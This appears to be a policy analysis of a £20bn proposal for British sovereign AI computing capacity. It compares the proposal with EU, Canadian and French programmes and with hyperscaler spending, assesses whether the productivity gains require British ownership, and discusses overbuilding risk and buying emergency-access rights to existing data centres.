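The signatories are asking for about five times everything the government has committed to AI. The £20bn is about 36 times what the Sovereign AI Fund has after its £60m increase in the Budget. That ratio exaggerates the change they want, because the fund is only a small part of public spending on AI.

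Foreign programmes are harder to compare because their headline figures often include private money. CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026) describes the EU's InvestAI as an attempt to mobilise €200bn from public and private sources. That is about £390 per person in the EU, at an assumed €1.15 to the pound, compared with £290 per person in Britain for the signatories' programme. But when the European Commission launched InvestAI, it expected companies to provide about three-quarters of the money. That leaves less than £100 per person in public money, although national governments also have their own programmes.

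According to CMS, Canada's government has earmarked nearly C$1bn (a little over £500m) of public money for computing and for bringing AI products to market. That is close to the size of the Sovereign AI Fund and far below £20bn. France pays for sovereign AI through France 2030, an investment plan that also covers industries such as nuclear power and hydrogen, so the plan's total budget is a poor guide to French spending on AI.

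The £20bn request would be large by the standards of other governments if most of it were public money, but would look fairly ordinary beside the EU's plans if companies provided half or more.

The British programme would still be tiny beside American corporate spending. Van Nieuwerburgh expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to invest more than $800bn between them in 2026, an average of about £120bn each. The programme would spend about 3 per cent of that average each year. Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put annual spending on data centres worldwide, including by governments, at almost $1tn.

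At least one signatory's company seems to accept that Britain can't compete on this scale. Matt Harris, who runs HPE in the UK and Ireland, argued in June that the country would not outspend the hyperscalers but could "out-strategise" them, the University of Bristol reported. He mentioned smart regulation and faster decisions. HPE's name appeared on the £20bn request in September. The two positions are compatible, because a country can build a fallback without trying to match Amazon.

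### Whether the economic gains need British ownership

According to Koopman, the Treasury cites estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade. The OBR's central forecast is lower, at 0.2 points a year by the medium term.

Even the lower figure could be worth more to the country than the programme's annual cost. After the building phase, the programme might cost about £5bn a year, or 0.16 per cent of GDP, with £4bn going on electricity and new chips and £1bn on interest. If it brought the OBR's expected gains forward by one year, GDP would be about 0.2 per cent higher, or £6bn a year, for as long as the lead lasted. Taxpayers might still lose money, since the government would collect less than half of the extra income in tax.

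But British-owned data centres would probably not bring the gains forward. A hospital that sorts its referral letters in half the time saves the same number of nursing hours whether the model runs in Leeds or Virginia. Business use of AI has also grown while the leading models have been American. The OBR cites official figures showing that 30 per cent of businesses used AI in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier.

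The OBR can't yet say how much AI has contributed to productivity. Growth in output per worker has sped up since late 2024 in information and communication, where one would expect AI to help first, but also in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably explains much less of the change.

The University of Bristol reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior official responsible for AI, said at London Tech Week in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. If productivity is the aim, making those models easier to deploy and spending the £200m that Kendall promised to help businesses adopt AI may achieve more per pound than a data centre.

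Ownership does matter to the economy in a few cases. A defence contractor barred from using American models needs one it can run itself. In a worldwide chip shortage, companies with guaranteed access to chips in Britain could keep working while others waited, although a foreign-owned data centre with the right contract could offer the same guarantee. And if AI developers eventually make very large profits, a country with no developers of its own will pay those profits to foreigners and collect less tax. This is a stronger argument for owning shares in successful AI companies, which is the Sovereign AI Fund's job, than for owning data centres.

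So the OECD's estimates are a good reason to use AI widely, but they do little to justify spending £20bn on British capacity. The signatories have a better argument in resilience, where the benefit comes from avoiding damage.

### Overbuilding and what companies would pay for anyway

Private investors are already planning a lot of capacity in Britain. The £28bn of confirmed investment in AI Growth Zones exceeds the signatories' whole programme and would buy about 900 megawatts if all of it were spent on fully equipped data centres. BT and Nscale are building without waiting for an answer to the letter. Some other pledges have less to do with data centres, such as Nvidia's £2bn, which is for investment in British startups, according to the University of Bristol.

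Public money spent on a data centre that a company would have built anyway adds no capacity. It would achieve more if spent on standby machines, security-cleared staff and protection from foreign legal orders.

Companies may also be building too much. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five large American companies' investment to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly rely on borrowing and complicated leases. He warns that lenders depend on a few tenants and on chips whose future value is uncertain. In November 2026 the Bank of England also warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, Reuters reported.

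A slump could both weaken and strengthen the signatories' case. Chips and half-empty data centres would become cheaper, so a government that had signed long contracts in 2027 would have overpaid. But foreign companies might also cancel their British projects, and capacity that looked unnecessary during the boom could become scarce. The Daily Star doubts that investors can fund all of the roughly 110 gigawatts of data centres planned worldwide.

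Ministers could reduce both risks by committing the money in stages. They might pay first for the capacity that essential services need as a fallback, then decide on the rest once they know how much private companies have built and what chips cost.

Ministers could also buy the right to use existing data centres in an emergency instead of building new ones. If Britain reached 6 gigawatts of capacity and operators agreed to hand over a tenth of it when needed, essential services would have 600 megawatts, nearly as much as £20bn would build. The state would have to pay for those rights, and the operators' ordinary customers would lose capacity when ministers used them. The arrangement would work well in an outage, but under an American ban it would work only at sites that could keep running without their American owner or manager.
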